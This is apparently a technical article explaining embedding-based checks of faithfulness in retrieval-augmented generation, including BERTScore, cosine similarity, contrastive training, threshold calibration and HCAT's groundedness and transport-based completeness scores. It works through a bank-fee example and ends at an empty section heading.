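# Embedding-based evaluation of faithfulness and safety in generated text

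## Turning text into vectors and comparing them

Embedding-based evaluation is a way to check a language model's output without having a person or a second language model read every line. A separate model, the encoder, turns each text into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a short calculation measures how close two embeddings are. Closeness to a trusted document counts as evidence that the document supports the text, and closeness to known abusive messages as evidence that the text is harmful. The strength of this evidence depends on what the encoder learns in training and on what the resulting numbers mean.

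Banks are among the likely users of embedding-based evaluation, because US practice requires them to validate every model before putting it into service. Sudjianto, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed embedding scores for this validation in *Human-Calibrated Automated Testing and Validation of Generative Language Models*. They were wary of using one language model to grade another, because the grader may have learned the same errors as the model under test, and an examiner cannot easily see how it produced its grade.

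The systems they had in mind use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A RAG system searches a fixed document collection for passages relevant to a question, usually by comparing embeddings. A language model then writes an answer from these passages, which are called the context. The fixed collection makes checking feasible because the checker only has to determine whether these documents support the answer. If a chatbot may draw on anything in its training data, the checker has no definite text to compare the answer with. The collection also limits which questions need testing. Sudjianto and colleagues group the documents by topic, sample from every group and have a language model write test questions from the samples, so that obscure topics get tested along with popular ones.

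Suppose a bank's collection contains three sentences:

- c1: "The student account has no monthly fee until the holder turns 26."
- c2: "Cash withdrawals abroad cost 2% of the amount."
- c3: "Accounts can be closed online at any time."

A student asks what the account costs, and the bank's assistant replies with two sentences:

- a1: "Students pay no monthly fee until they are 26."
- a2: "Withdrawing cash abroad is free."

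The documents support a1 but contradict a2, and a student who believes a2 will lose 2% on every withdrawal. A useful score would be high for a1 and low for a2.

### Why counting shared words fell short

Older automatic scores count the words that two texts share. BLEU, which IBM researchers devised for machine translation, measures how many of the word sequences in a new text also occur in a reference text. ROUGE does much the same for summaries, but gives more weight to how much of the reference appears in the new text. Counting shared words works tolerably on the bank's first sentence, where five of the nine words in a1 (no, monthly, fee, until, 26) also appear in c1.

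Counting shared words stops working when a text says the same thing in other words. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019), which introduced an early embedding-based score, gives the example of the reference "people like foreign cars". BLEU ranks "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars", because the wrong sentence repeats two words in the right order and the correct one repeats only "cars". Language models paraphrase constantly, so a score that drops with paraphrase will underrate many good answers. Embeddings were meant to fix this by comparing meanings instead of spellings.

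### From tokens to one vector

An encoder first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector. The layers of a neural network then adjust each vector according to the tokens around it, so the word "free" in a2 gets a different vector from "free" in "I am free on Tuesday". The adjusted vectors are called token embeddings, and a text has one per token.

To produce one vector for a whole sentence, an encoder needs a final step that reduces the token embeddings to a fixed size. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) averages them, as many encoders still do. *Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) starts from a language model that processes text from left to right, so only the last position can draw on the whole text. It adds an end marker there and keeps only that marker's vector. Its smallest encoder produces 1,024 numbers per text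 and its largest 4,096, regardless of the text's length.

Representing a text as a single vector loses detail but makes comparisons faster. BERT, the language model Reimers and Gurevych built on, normally takes in two texts together and scores the pair. Finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences this way takes almost 50 million runs of the network, or about 65 hours on the hardware they used. With one embedding per sentence, the network runs 10,000 times, which took about 5 seconds, and comparing the embeddings took about a hundredth of a second. A bank can likewise embed its documents once and compare every new answer with all of them.

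The loss of detail shows up on harder material. Reimers and Gurevych tested their encoder on judging whether two arguments about gun control, gay marriage or the death penalty make the same point for the same reason, on topics that were absent from training. Its Spearman correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree, was about 7 points lower than that of BERT reading the pairs together, on a scale where 100 is perfect. They attribute the gap to BERT's ability to compare the two texts word by word. An encoder has to compute the vector for c2 without seeing a2.

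### Cosine similarity

The usual comparison between two embeddings is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. For vectors u and v it is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

where u · v, the dot product, multiplies the vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results, and ‖u‖ is the length of u, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates.

The dot product of u = (1, 2, 2) and v = (2, 1, 2) is 1×2 + 2×1 + 2×2 = 8. Each vector has length √9 = 3, so their cosine is 8 / (3 × 3), or about 0.89. Doubling v to (4, 2, 4) doubles both the dot product and v's length, so the cosine doesn't change. It depends only on the vectors' directions. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles, and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

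There is nothing about language in this formula. Whether 0.89 says anything about two sentences depends entirely on where the encoder has put them.

### Contrastive training

A language model with only its ordinary training produces vectors that reflect sentence similarity rather poorly. Reimers and Gurevych averaged BERT's raw outputs into sentence vectors and compared the cosines between them with human ratings of sentence similarity on seven datasets. The average correlation was 54.8, lower than the 61.3 they got by averaging older word vectors that ignore context. After further training on labelled sentence pairs, their encoder reached 74.9.

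The now standard form of such training is contrastive. The developer collects pairs of texts that belong together, and training pulls the two members of each pair closer while pushing them away from everything else. Gao, Yao and Chen (2021), in *SimCSE*, write the quantity to minimise, for one text in a batch, as

loss = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ) ]

Here s⁺ is the cosine between the text and its true partner, and the sⱼ are the cosines between the text and every candidate partner in the batch, including the true one. The fraction behaves like the probability of picking the true partner from the batch, and the loss falls to zero as that probability approaches 1. The temperature τ sets how much a small difference in cosine affects the loss.

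Much of what the encoder learns depends on the negatives, the wrong candidates. If the text is c2 and the negative is a soup recipe, the encoder already separates them and learns next to nothing. The survey *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (2026) explains that developers look for "hard" negatives, texts that resemble the right partner but aren't it, because these force the encoder to learn finer distinctions. Gao and colleagues took theirs from datasets where people had written, for a given sentence, one sentence that must be true and one that must be false. Using the false ones as hard negatives raised the correlation with human similarity ratings from 84.9 to 86.2. This is encouraging for a case like a2, but the gain is small, and the ratings measure general similarity, not the ability to spot a contradiction.

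Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, describe contrastive training as typical of both the older encoders derived from BERT and the later ones derived from large language models. For Qwen3 Embedding, Zhang and colleagues used a language model to write about 150 million training pairs, then kept about 12 million of the better ones for a second round of training. *Giga-Embeddings* (2026) uses three contrastive stages, starting with broad data and adding hard negatives in the second.

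The training pairs determine which texts an encoder treats as similar. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) says that a model's notion of similarity "depends entirely on what it was trained to do". A developer who wants a search tool will pair questions with the passages that answer them, so the vector for "What does it cost to take out cash in Spain?" should be close to the vector for c2, even though the two are not paraphrases. A checker has to determine whether a document supports a sentence, and none of the usual kinds of pair matches that relation exactly.

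### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

To act on a score, someone has to choose a threshold. Suppose reviewers at the bank have read 100 answers and found 20 of them bad. The bank then scores the same answers and flags every one below 0.70.

| | Flagged (below 0.70) | Passed (0.70 or above) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad answers | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Good answers | 8 | 72 | 80 |

The detection rate is the share of bad answers that the method flags, here 15 of 20, or 75%. The false alarm rate is the share of good answers that it flags by mistake, 8 of 80, or 10%. Raising the threshold catches more bad answers and also produces more false alarms. (For a score that measures closeness to harmful examples the direction flips, and high values trigger the flag.)

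The effect of a 10% false alarm rate depends on how rare bad answers are. If only 20 answers in 1,000 are bad, a check that catches 75% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the good ones gives 15 correct flags and 98 mistaken ones, so about seven in eight flagged answers are fine.

Both rates change with the threshold. The AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures how well a score separates good answers from bad ones without using a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen good answer scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one. Suppose two bad answers score 0.55 and 0.78, and three good ones score 0.70, 0.82 and 0.90. Of the six pairs of one bad and one good answer, only the pair with 0.78 and 0.70 is in the wrong order, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so subtracting 0.1 from every score would leave it unchanged,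 but a threshold of 0.70 would then flag three of the five answers instead of one.

### Why a cosine of 0.8 has no fixed meaning

That difference between order and level matters a good deal with cosines, because embeddings mostly do not point evenly in all directions. If they did, two unrelated sentences would score about 0 on average. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured the cosine between randomly chosen words in three language models of the time and found that the average was clearly positive in almost every layer. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the vectors all sat in a narrow cone, with an average cosine of roughly 0.6 in the lower-middle layers and close to 1 in the last.

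Two vectors that share a large component can have a high cosine even if their other components differ. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. Adding a third coordinate of 3 to both gives (1, 0, 3) and (0, 1, 3). These have dot product 9 and length √10 each, so their cosine is 0.9, even though the difference between them is the same as before.

Contrastive training helps by pushing unrelated texts apart, and Gao and colleagues give a mathematical argument that it evens out the space. But unrelated texts can still have high cosine similarity after this training. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, computed the average cosine of random text pairs for 19 encoders. The average was 0.996 for GPT-2, which had no contrastive training. Among the contrastively trained encoders, it was 0.016 for all-mpnet-base,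 0.308 for BGE-large and 0.707 for multilingual-E5-large.

The loss formula suggests part of the reason. Add the same amount to every cosine in it and the fraction stays the same, so the formula rewards gaps between cosines and is indifferent to their level. With a low temperature even tiny gaps suffice. If the true partner leads a single rival by 0.05, the fraction is 0.73 at τ = 0.05 and 0.99 at τ = 0.01. The E5 family trains at 0.01, as Tacheny (2026) notes in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*

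Tacheny's experiment shows that a threshold suited to one encoder may not suit another. Six widely used encoders scored 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, with the ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The encoders' rankings of the pairs matched the human rankings about equally well (Spearman correlations of 0.81 to 0.86, where 1 is perfect). But pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of about 0.7 or more with three of the encoders, and only about 0.2 with e5-base and gte-base. A threshold of 0.8 accepted 17.5% of the pairs with one encoder and 84.5% with another, while people had rated 24.5% of the pairs 0.8 or higher.

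Newer encoders also differ in their typical similarity scores. In *G-IdiomAlign* (2026), a benchmark of idioms matched across languages, the same 18,785 pairs of definitions have an average similarity of 0.67 with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and 0.78 with Qwen3-Embedding-8B. Scores may also shift within a single encoder, because many recent ones take an instruction along with the text. Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, found that the same Wikipedia texts filled the embedding space far less evenly under instructions for classification than under instructions for search. A bank that changes the instruction should probably check its threshold again.

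In some models, the cosine between two embeddings can be arbitrary. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, proved this for certain linear models of the kind that recommend films, where training fits the dot product of a user's vector and an item's vector. Suppose two items have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), so their cosine is 0. Tripling the first coordinate of every item and dividing the first coordinate of every user by three leaves every prediction unchanged, but the items become (3, 1) and (3, −1), and their cosine rises to 0.8. The training data give no reason to prefer either version. Steck and colleagues expect similar problems in deep networks but do not prove it, and one of their remedies is to train on cosine directly, as the contrastive loss above does. For encoders trained that way, there is better support for the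 milder complaint that the level of the scores differs from one encoder to another.

The order of the scores is more reliable. Parupudi tried 18 alternatives to cosine. On encoders without a few dominant directions, such as multilingual-E5-large, the best alternatives improved the ranking of pairs by a negligible 0.001 on average. So high scores for unrelated texts don't necessarily spoil a ranking. But a reviewer who sees a cosine of 0.8 next to a2 cannot tell whether that is high without knowing the score the same encoder gives to a2 and c3, a sentence about closing accounts.

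## What it means for a text to be faithful to a set of documents

An answer is faithful to a document collection if the documents support everything it states. A statement they don't support is a hallucination, even if it is true. Usage varies between fields, and Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025) remark in *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* that a universal definition is hard to give, since a summary should agree with its source, whereas an open question has no source, only a right answer. A RAG system has a source, so the definition depends on what "support" means.

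### The "according to" test

In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) give a definition that people can apply without training in logic. They call a statement s "attributable to identified sources" if a reader would accept the sentence "According to P, s", where P is the set of passages that the system gives as its source. A reader would accept "According to c1, students pay no monthly fee until they are 26" but not "According to c2, withdrawing cash abroad is free".

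The full definition has four conditions:

1. The system supplies P, one or more parts of the collection, along with s.
2. A reader can tell what s means, given the conversation so far and the time of writing.
3. Written out so that it stands alone, s is a declarative statement.
4. A generic reader would affirm "According to P, s", with a chosen level of confidence.

Writing the statement out in full matters because the meaning of an answer can depend on the conversation before it. In Rashkin and colleagues' example, a system says of George Harrison "he was 25 years old", meaning that he was 25 when his album "Wonderwall Music" came out. The source gives his date of birth (February 1943) and the album's release date (November 1968), so a reader has to subtract to check his age. A statement that follows from the source by a simple inference like this counts as supported.

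Because no generic reader exists, Rashkin and colleagues had five annotators judge each output and used the majority verdict. The annotators first decided whether they understood the output without seeing the source, because seeing it tempts people to fill in what the output leaves unclear. They then saw the source and failed the whole output if any detail was unsupported. Under that rule, the bank's reply fails because of a2, regardless of a1.

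### True but unsupported, supported but false

Factual accuracy is agreement with the world, and it can come apart from faithfulness in both directions. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, write the two criteria side by side. Let R be the reference text and c a claim in the answer:

- The answer is unfaithful if, for some c, R does not support c.
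- The answer is factually incorrect if, for some c, R contradicts c, or c is a specific claim and false.

Suppose the bank's assistant adds that Spain uses the euro. The answer is then factually correct but unfaithful, because none of the three documents mentions this. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) call such additions factual hallucinations and consider them acceptable if they improve the summary. One of their summarisers correctly dated a London election to 2016, although the article gave no year. But when people checked summaries of 500 BBC articles, over 90% of the material the systems had added from outside the articles was wrong. Current models contain much more factual knowledge than those of 2020. Rejecting even true additions still has a practical advantage for a bank, since a reviewer who has only the documents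 can't tell a correct addition from an invented one.

The choice of criterion can greatly change results. Valjakka and colleagues had people label 900 answers to general-knowledge questions for factual errors, then had language-model judges label the same answers. People found 166 of the 300 answers from one small model correct. GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 110 of these when the prompt asked about support from the short reference answer, but only 20 when it asked about factual errors. Most of the 110 flags were reasonable as judgments of support rather than of factual accuracy.

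In the opposite case, the documents contain a false statement. If c2 contains a misprint and the real charge is 3%, then "the charge is 2%" is faithful but false. FaithEval, a benchmark for this kind of conflict, includes passages stating that wood is magnetic. According to *aiXamine* (2025), a suite of safety tests that uses FaithEval, the faithful response follows the passage. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that models often revert to common knowledge in such cases, which is usually preferable outside the test. Valjakka and colleagues' factual criterion treats any contradiction of the reference as an error, so it would mark the correct figure of 3% wrong.

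Outdated documents are a more ordinary version of the same problem. The definition of attribution uses time only to fix the meaning of phrases like "15 years ago", and doesn't require P to still be in force. An answer based on a bank's price list from last year passes the test even if the bank has since replaced the list, and comparing the two texts won't reveal the change. Arora, Avaiya and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Spine for LLMs and Agentic Systems*, therefore check separately whether the documents had been replaced by the date of the decision and whether the user was allowed to see them. Both checks need records about the documents as well as their text.

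### Relevance, omissions and refusals

If a student asks about fees, "Accounts can be closed online at any time" is a faithful reply but a useless one. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left out relevance to keep support separate from other qualities. The review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes FACTS Grounding, a Google DeepMind benchmark that also judges these separately, first checking whether a response is eligible and then whether the source document supports it.

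Completeness is harder to separate from faithfulness. If the assistant says "Students pay no monthly fee" and drops the age limit, the sentence claims more than c1 supports. Rashkin and colleagues told annotators to count "missing important context" as a failure. But suppose the bank has a fourth document, which says that the waiver lapses if the account is overdrawn. The sentence a1 still passes when P is c1 alone, and is misleading only to someone who also reads the fourth document. *HAD* (2025), a paper on hallucination detection, lists omission as a faithfulness error, but only for tasks that require covering the source completely. Helping a student decide whether to open an account is arguably such a task. A checker that goes through the answer sentence by sentence will probably miss the omitted exception, because it isn't in any sentence.

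Faithfulness also depends on P when documents contradict each other. *ConflictRAG* (2026) gives the example of a search on vitamin D that returns a 2010 guideline of 400 IU (international units) and a 2020 guideline of 600–800 IU. Each figure passes the "according to" test if P is the guideline it came from. If P contains both guidelines, a careful reader would accept only a statement that reports both figures with their dates. A checker that looks for the best supporting passage will pass either figure alone without detecting the conflict. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) evaluates separately whether the sources support a response and whether the response treats the disagreement appropriately. For example, sources differ on how many people have been on the International Space Station, and a response that presents the figures as a debate fails the second check.

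A refusal such as "I can't find that in the documents" makes no claim about the account, so by the formula above an assistant that refuses every question is perfectly faithful. Some researchers define faithfulness more broadly to avoid this. In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) ask each question twice, once with a passage that contains the answer and once with a passage altered to remove it. A faithful model must answer the first time and abstain the second. Most of the 39 models they tested leaned towards answering. Gemma-4-31B answered 23% of the questions it should have declined and declined 7.5% of those it could have answered. Some of the answers given without evidence were correct, presumably from memory, but these still fail the attribution test. It seems best to count refusals separately and give them no faithfulness score, as the software by Arora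 and colleagues does when there is nothing to measure. A score of 0 would penalise proper refusals, and a score of 1 would reward needless ones.

Faithfulness also differs from agreement among a model's own answers. Some hallucination detectors, such as SelfCheckGPT, ask a model the same question several times and treat disagreement as a warning sign (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026, *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data*). Disagreement is a useful sign that a model is guessing, but this method doesn't compare the answers with c2. A model whose training data are full of banks with free withdrawals may produce a2 ten times out of ten, and the ten copies will have nearly identical embeddings.

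### Why similarity cannot be the same thing as support

Consider two sentences:

- F: "All fees are waived."
- M: "The monthly fee is waived."

A document that says F supports M, but a document that says only M doesn't support F, because there may be other fees. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, since cos(F, M) = cos(M, F). If the value is 0.85, a threshold of 0.85 or lower wrongly accepts M as support for F, and a higher threshold wrongly rejects F as support for M. So when only one of two sentences supports the other, checking both directions produces exactly one error, whatever the encoder and threshold. *AWE* (2018), a paper on word embeddings for entailment, makes the same objection to symmetric distances.

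The argument is sound only for scores that stay the same when the texts are swapped, and a score built from cosines can change. *Multi-facet Universal Schema* (2021) gives each phrase several vectors, finds the best match in one phrase for every vector of the other, and averages the results. If F had separate vectors for monthly fees and card fees and M had only one, for monthly fees, M's vector would have a good match in F, but F's card-fee vector would have none in M. An encoder that takes different instructions for documents and answers also makes the score asymmetric.

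However, an asymmetric measure doesn't by itself identify which of two sentences entails the other. Yoda, Tsukagoshi and colleagues (2023), in *Sentence Representations via Gaussian Embedding*, represented each sentence as a region of the embedding space, with a centre and a spread, and compared regions with a measure that depends on their order. When one sentence entailed the other, the BERT version identified the entailing one only 64% of the time after training on entailments and contradictions. Always choosing the longer sentence would have been right 81% of the time. Accuracy reached 92% when the training data also included entailments in reverse order, labelled as wrong.

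Defenders of plain cosine similarity can reply that they use it as a proxy for support, so it only has to correlate with support. They can add that a checker always tests an answer against a document, so it seldom has to handle both F→M and M→F. There is some evidence for this. In Yoda and colleagues' tests, a simple threshold on ordinary sentence embeddings decided correctly whether one sentence entailed another in 80% of cases, averaged over three datasets. But on the two larger datasets it scored 75% and 78%, compared with about 65% for always answering "not entailed", and the encoder had been trained on pairs from both of those datasets.

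The reply also needs evidence from unsupported sentences that are on the right topic. Suppose the documents support 25 of 100 sentences. Another 50 are off topic and get low scores. The last 25 are on topic but unsupported, and their scores are no different from those of the supported sentences. A random supported sentence scores higher than an off-topic one every time and higher than an on-topic unsupported one half the time, so the AUC is (50 × 1 + 25 × 0.5) / 75, or 0.83. This overstates how well the scores would detect a RAG system's mistakes. The system writes its answers from passages on the right topic, so nearly all its mistakes will resemble the last 25 sentences, where the AUC is 0.5. Malin and colleagues warn that sentences stating different facts can have very similar embeddings because they share a subject.

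A convincing test would use answers from the system being evaluated, including many near misses, such as answers with a dropped condition or an overbroad "all". It would report both kinds of error at the threshold in use. The human labels would also need to measure faithfulness. Valjakka and colleagues stress that agreement among raters applying one criterion doesn't establish that their labels measure another. In early work, Maynez and colleagues found that BERTScore tracked human judgements of faithfulness less closely than entailment did.

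### From one passage to a whole collection

Some claims need several documents to support them. Rashkin and colleagues mention the claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The films last 178, 179 and 201 minutes, so the claim is right, but if each film has its own document, no single document supports it. The definition allows for this because P may have several parts, but common automatic versions of it don't. The survey by Zhang, Hu and colleagues describes one that scores each sentence by its highest entailment probability from any single passage, then averages the scores. This method would probably give the 558-minute claim a low score.

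Zur, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2025), in *On the Merits of LLM-Based Corpus Enrichment*, use a procedure that can combine documents. They had language models write new passages for a search collection and wanted to know whether the existing documents supported them. For each sentence, the procedure builds up a set of at most k documents:

1. Start with an empty set.
2. Try adding each remaining document, and keep the one that gives the enlarged set the highest score from an entailment model.
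3. If that score is at least 0.5, stop and count the sentence as supported.
4. Otherwise repeat step 2. If k documents don't reach 0.5, the sentence scores 0.

The faithfulness score is the share of sentences that the documents support, and different sentences may rely on different documents. The bank's reply would score 50% if the entailment model judged both sentences correctly, whereas Rashkin and colleagues' annotators would fail the whole reply. A share is more informative for long texts, though a 20-sentence answer that scores 95% still has one unsupported sentence.

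Allowing more documents raised scores substantially. On one dataset, passages that Llama 3 wrote from memory scored 46% with k = 1 and 76% with k = 5. Passages that GPT-4 rewrote from an existing document rose from 97% to 100%. Even existing relevant passages, which Zur and colleagues checked against the rest of the collection, rose from 64% to 84%.

It is unclear how much of this rise is real joint support, because a search for the highest score also finds the entailment model's mistakes. If the model wrongly accepted one unsuitable document in 1,000, independently each time, a search through 1,000 unsuitable documents would wrongly accept at least one 63% of the time, and larger sets create more chances for error. The procedure can also miss real support because it picks documents one at a time. In the film example, the first document hardly helps until the other two are present, so the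 search may start with an irrelevant document and fill the set before it has all three. The search also stops as soon as it finds support, so it never looks for a document that contradicts the sentence.

The procedure also takes a lot of compute. With 1,000 candidates and k = 5, one sentence can take 4,990 runs of the entailment model. Cosines with stored embeddings take far less compute, but each one gives information about only one document.

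## How similarity scores for faithfulness are calculated

Cosine similarity compares two texts at a time. An answer usually has several sentences and its context has more, so a score for the whole answer has to combine many cosine similarities. Methods differ in the size of the pieces of text they compare and in how they combine the results, and both choices affect which mistakes the score can detect.

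### BERTScore

BERTScore compares tokens. It takes a reference text and a candidate text, computes a token embedding for every token in both, and pairs each token with the most similar token in the other text. Zhang and colleagues, who developed it for machine translation and image captions, define three numbers:

- precision P: for each candidate token, take its highest cosine with any reference token, then average over the candidate
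- recall R: for each reference token, take its highest cosine with any candidate token, then average over the reference
- F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose the reference is "no monthly fee", the candidate is "no fee", and the cosines (made up for illustration) are as follows:

| | no | monthly | fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| **no** | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| **fee** | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.93 |

The two candidate tokens have best matches of 0.95 and 0.93, so precision is 0.94. Recall also includes "monthly", whose best match is 0.60, so it is (0.95 + 0.60 + 0.93) / 3, or 0.83. F1 is 0.88.

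Precision can miss an answer that overstates the document by leaving a word out, even though it seems suited to faithfulness because it checks whether everything in the answer has a counterpart in the document. If an answer shortens "no monthly fee" to "no fee", it promises more than the document does, but its precision is still nearly perfect. Recall does drop, but it would also drop if the answer left out something harmless.

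Precision and recall can give very different results. Zhang and colleagues compared both with human judgments of twelve image-captioning systems. Recall had a correlation of 0.89 with the share of captions that people rated at least as good as human ones, and precision had one of −0.11. For shortened sentences, recall correlated more strongly than precision with ratings of preserved meaning (0.64 against 0.36) but less strongly with ratings of grammar (0.29 against 0.47). Zhang and colleagues recommend F1 for translation, where it was the most dependable of the three measures. None of these tests measured faithfulness to a document collection.

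BERTScore can optionally give rare tokens more weight. A token's weight is then −log of the share of reference sentences that contain it, so "2%" would usually count for more than "the". This weighting raised the captioning correlation from 0.89 to 0.92 but helped only sometimes in translation. BERTScore takes its token embeddings from a middle layer of the encoder (the 17th of 24 in the model that Zhang and colleagues recommend for English) because scores from the last layers agreed less well with human judgments.

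Zhang and colleagues also noticed that the scores fell in a narrow range. They computed the average score b of a million random sentence pairs and rescaled each score s to (s − b) / (1 − b). This changed one English-to-German system's F1 from 0.867 to 0.656. After rescaling, a score of 0 means that two sentences are as similar as the average random pair. Rescaling doesn't change how texts rank, and a score of 0.656 still doesn't correspond to a fixed level of support from the source text.

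On 560 German-to-English translations, BERTScore handled synonyms and changes of word order well but often missed factual errors. One translation named a lack of English, instead of German, as the obstacle to finding a job. People ranked it 558th for closeness to the reference, while BERTScore ranked it 131st. Another put the closure of Hungary's border on Tuesday night instead of Monday night. People ranked it 413th, and BERTScore ranked it 135th. In each case nearly every token has a good match, so one wrong word barely changes the average similarity.

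### From words to sentences

Sudjianto and colleagues apply the same idea to sentences. They call their framework Human-Calibrated Automated Testing (HCAT), because a later step fits the raw scores to human verdicts. Each sentence gets one embedding. For an answer with sentences a1 to ak and a context with sentences c1 to cn, the groundedness score is

S(ai) = the highest of cos(ai, c1), …, cos(ai, cn)

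groundedness = [S(a1) + … + S(ak)] / k

This is BERTScore's precision with sentences in place of tokens. For the bank assistant's reply, suppose the encoder gives these similarities, which are again illustrative:

| | c1 (no fee until 26) | c2 (2% abroad) | c3 (closing online) | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a1** (no fee until 26) | 0.91 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.91 |
| **a2** (free abroad) | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.30 | 0.84 |
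| **Highest** | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.40 | |

Groundedness is (0.91 + 0.84) / 2 = 0.875, although a2 is false. Sentence a2 scores 0.84 because c2 is about the same subject, and the formula does not detect that c2 contradicts it.

A stricter variant takes the lowest S(ai) instead of the mean. HCAT gives a formula for this minimum for two related scores, and for groundedness it identifies the lowest-scoring sentence as a possible hallucination. Here that sentence is a2, so a reviewer who started with it would find the mistake. But a minimum of 0.84 would probably not prompt anyone to review the answer.

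As answers get longer, the mean can hide a single unsupported sentence, and the minimum becomes more likely to fail a faithful answer. If 19 sentences score 0.90 and one invented sentence scores 0.30, the mean is still 0.87, while the minimum is 0.30. But if each well-supported sentence has an independent 5% chance of falling below the threshold because of unusual wording, a faithful answer of 20 sentences has a 64% chance of failing under the minimum. A threshold chosen on short answers may therefore flag far too many long ones.

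Groundedness also depends on how much context the system fetches. Adding a sentence to the context can raise S(ai) but never lower it, so a system that fetches 50 passages per question will tend to score higher than one that fetches five, even if both give the same answer. Comparing two systems by this score is fair only if they fetch similar amounts of context.

Completeness is the same calculation in the other direction. It takes each context sentence's highest similarity to any answer sentence, then averages these values over the context. In the example, this is (0.91 + 0.84 + 0.40) / 3, or about 0.72. Here c2 counts as well covered even though the answer gets it wrong. Most of the shortfall from a perfect score of 1 comes from c3, which the student didn't ask about.

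HCAT defines completeness as coverage of all *relevant* information, but the plain average includes every context sentence. If the system had retrieved seven more off-topic sentences, each with a best match of 0.40, the completeness score for the same answer would be about 0.50. Sudjianto and colleagues allow weights on the context sentences, and giving c3 a weight of zero would raise completeness to 0.875. Someone then has to decide which sentences matter, perhaps based on their similarity to the question.

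Two further HCAT scores use the question and follow the same pattern:

| Score | Averages over the sentences of | Looks for the best match in |
|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | the answer | the context |
| Completeness | the context | the answer |
| Context relevancy | the question | the context |
| Answer relevancy | the answer | the question |

When a question is a single sentence, as most are, context relevancy is the highest similarity between the question and any context sentence. One good passage among 50 useless ones is enough for a high score. This is reasonable for checking whether the search found anything useful, but the score doesn't measure how much irrelevant text the search also returned.

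### Completeness as a transport problem

Taking the best match for each sentence separately lets one answer sentence serve as the match for any number of context sentences. Optimal transport, a branch of mathematics about moving material at the lowest cost, removes this freedom. Imagine that each of the n context sentences is a pile with 1/n of some earth, and each of the k answer sentences is a hole with room for 1/k. Moving earth from ci to aj costs the amount moved times the distance between the two embeddings, here 1 minus their cosine. The Wasserstein distance, also known as the earth mover's distance, is the cost of the cheapest plan that empties every pile and fills every hole:

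W(C, A) = minimum over all plans γ of Σ γij d(ci, aj)

where γij is the amount moved from ci to aj. Sudjianto and colleagues propose it as a second completeness score, with a low distance indicating good coverage.

In the bank example, each context sentence has a third of the earth and each answer sentence has room for half. The plan with the smallest total distance sends all of c1 to a1 and all of c2 to a2, and splits c3 evenly between them. That distance is (0.09 + 0.16) / 3 + (0.60 + 0.70) / 6 = 0.30. Over two thirds of it comes from c3, so this score has the same problem with irrelevant context as the simpler one. The distance is also symmetric, so swapping the context and the answer doesn't change it. An answer that adds a sentence unsupported by the context will therefore usually look less complete, even though it leaves nothing out.

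HCAT then replaces the minimum with a simpler formula, the average of all nk pairwise distances, and describes this as an approximation. The average is the cost of one particular plan, which spreads every pile evenly over all the holes. The Wasserstein distance is the lowest cost of any plan, so the average is an upper bound on it and may be far above it. For the bank's reply, the average is 0.46 and the Wasserstein distance is 0.30.

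The error is easiest to see with a perfect answer. Suppose the context has two sentences whose similarity to each other is 0.35, and the answer repeats both word for word. The true distance is 0, since each sentence is matched with its own copy. But the average of the four pairwise distances (0, 0.65, 0.65 and 0) is 0.325.

If the answer instead states the first sentence twice and omits the second, the true distance rises to 0.325, because half the earth has to travel 0.65. The average is still 0.325, so it gives the same score to a complete answer and to one that leaves out half the context, even though a completeness score should distinguish them.

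If all embeddings have length 1, the average of the pairwise distances equals 1 minus the dot product of the mean context embedding and the mean answer embedding. Averaging the distances is therefore equivalent to averaging each text into one vector before comparing them, which loses all information about which sentences match. This shortcut is also hardly needed, because ordinary software can find the plan with the smallest total distance for a few dozen sentences almost instantly.

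It is less clear whether true transport improves on best matches. Malin and colleagues cite work in which Word Mover's Distance, which applies the transport calculation to word embeddings, beats BERTScore on most tasks. Zhang and colleagues compared the two matching rules on translations from seven languages into English, using the same encoder and refinements for both. With all the refinements, BERTScore agreed better with human ratings for four languages and transport for three, and the correlations never differed by more than 0.008. Zhang and colleagues developed BERTScore, so they had an interest in this result, but it suggests that the choice of encoder and layer matters more than the matching rule.

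### Distance from an entailment boundary

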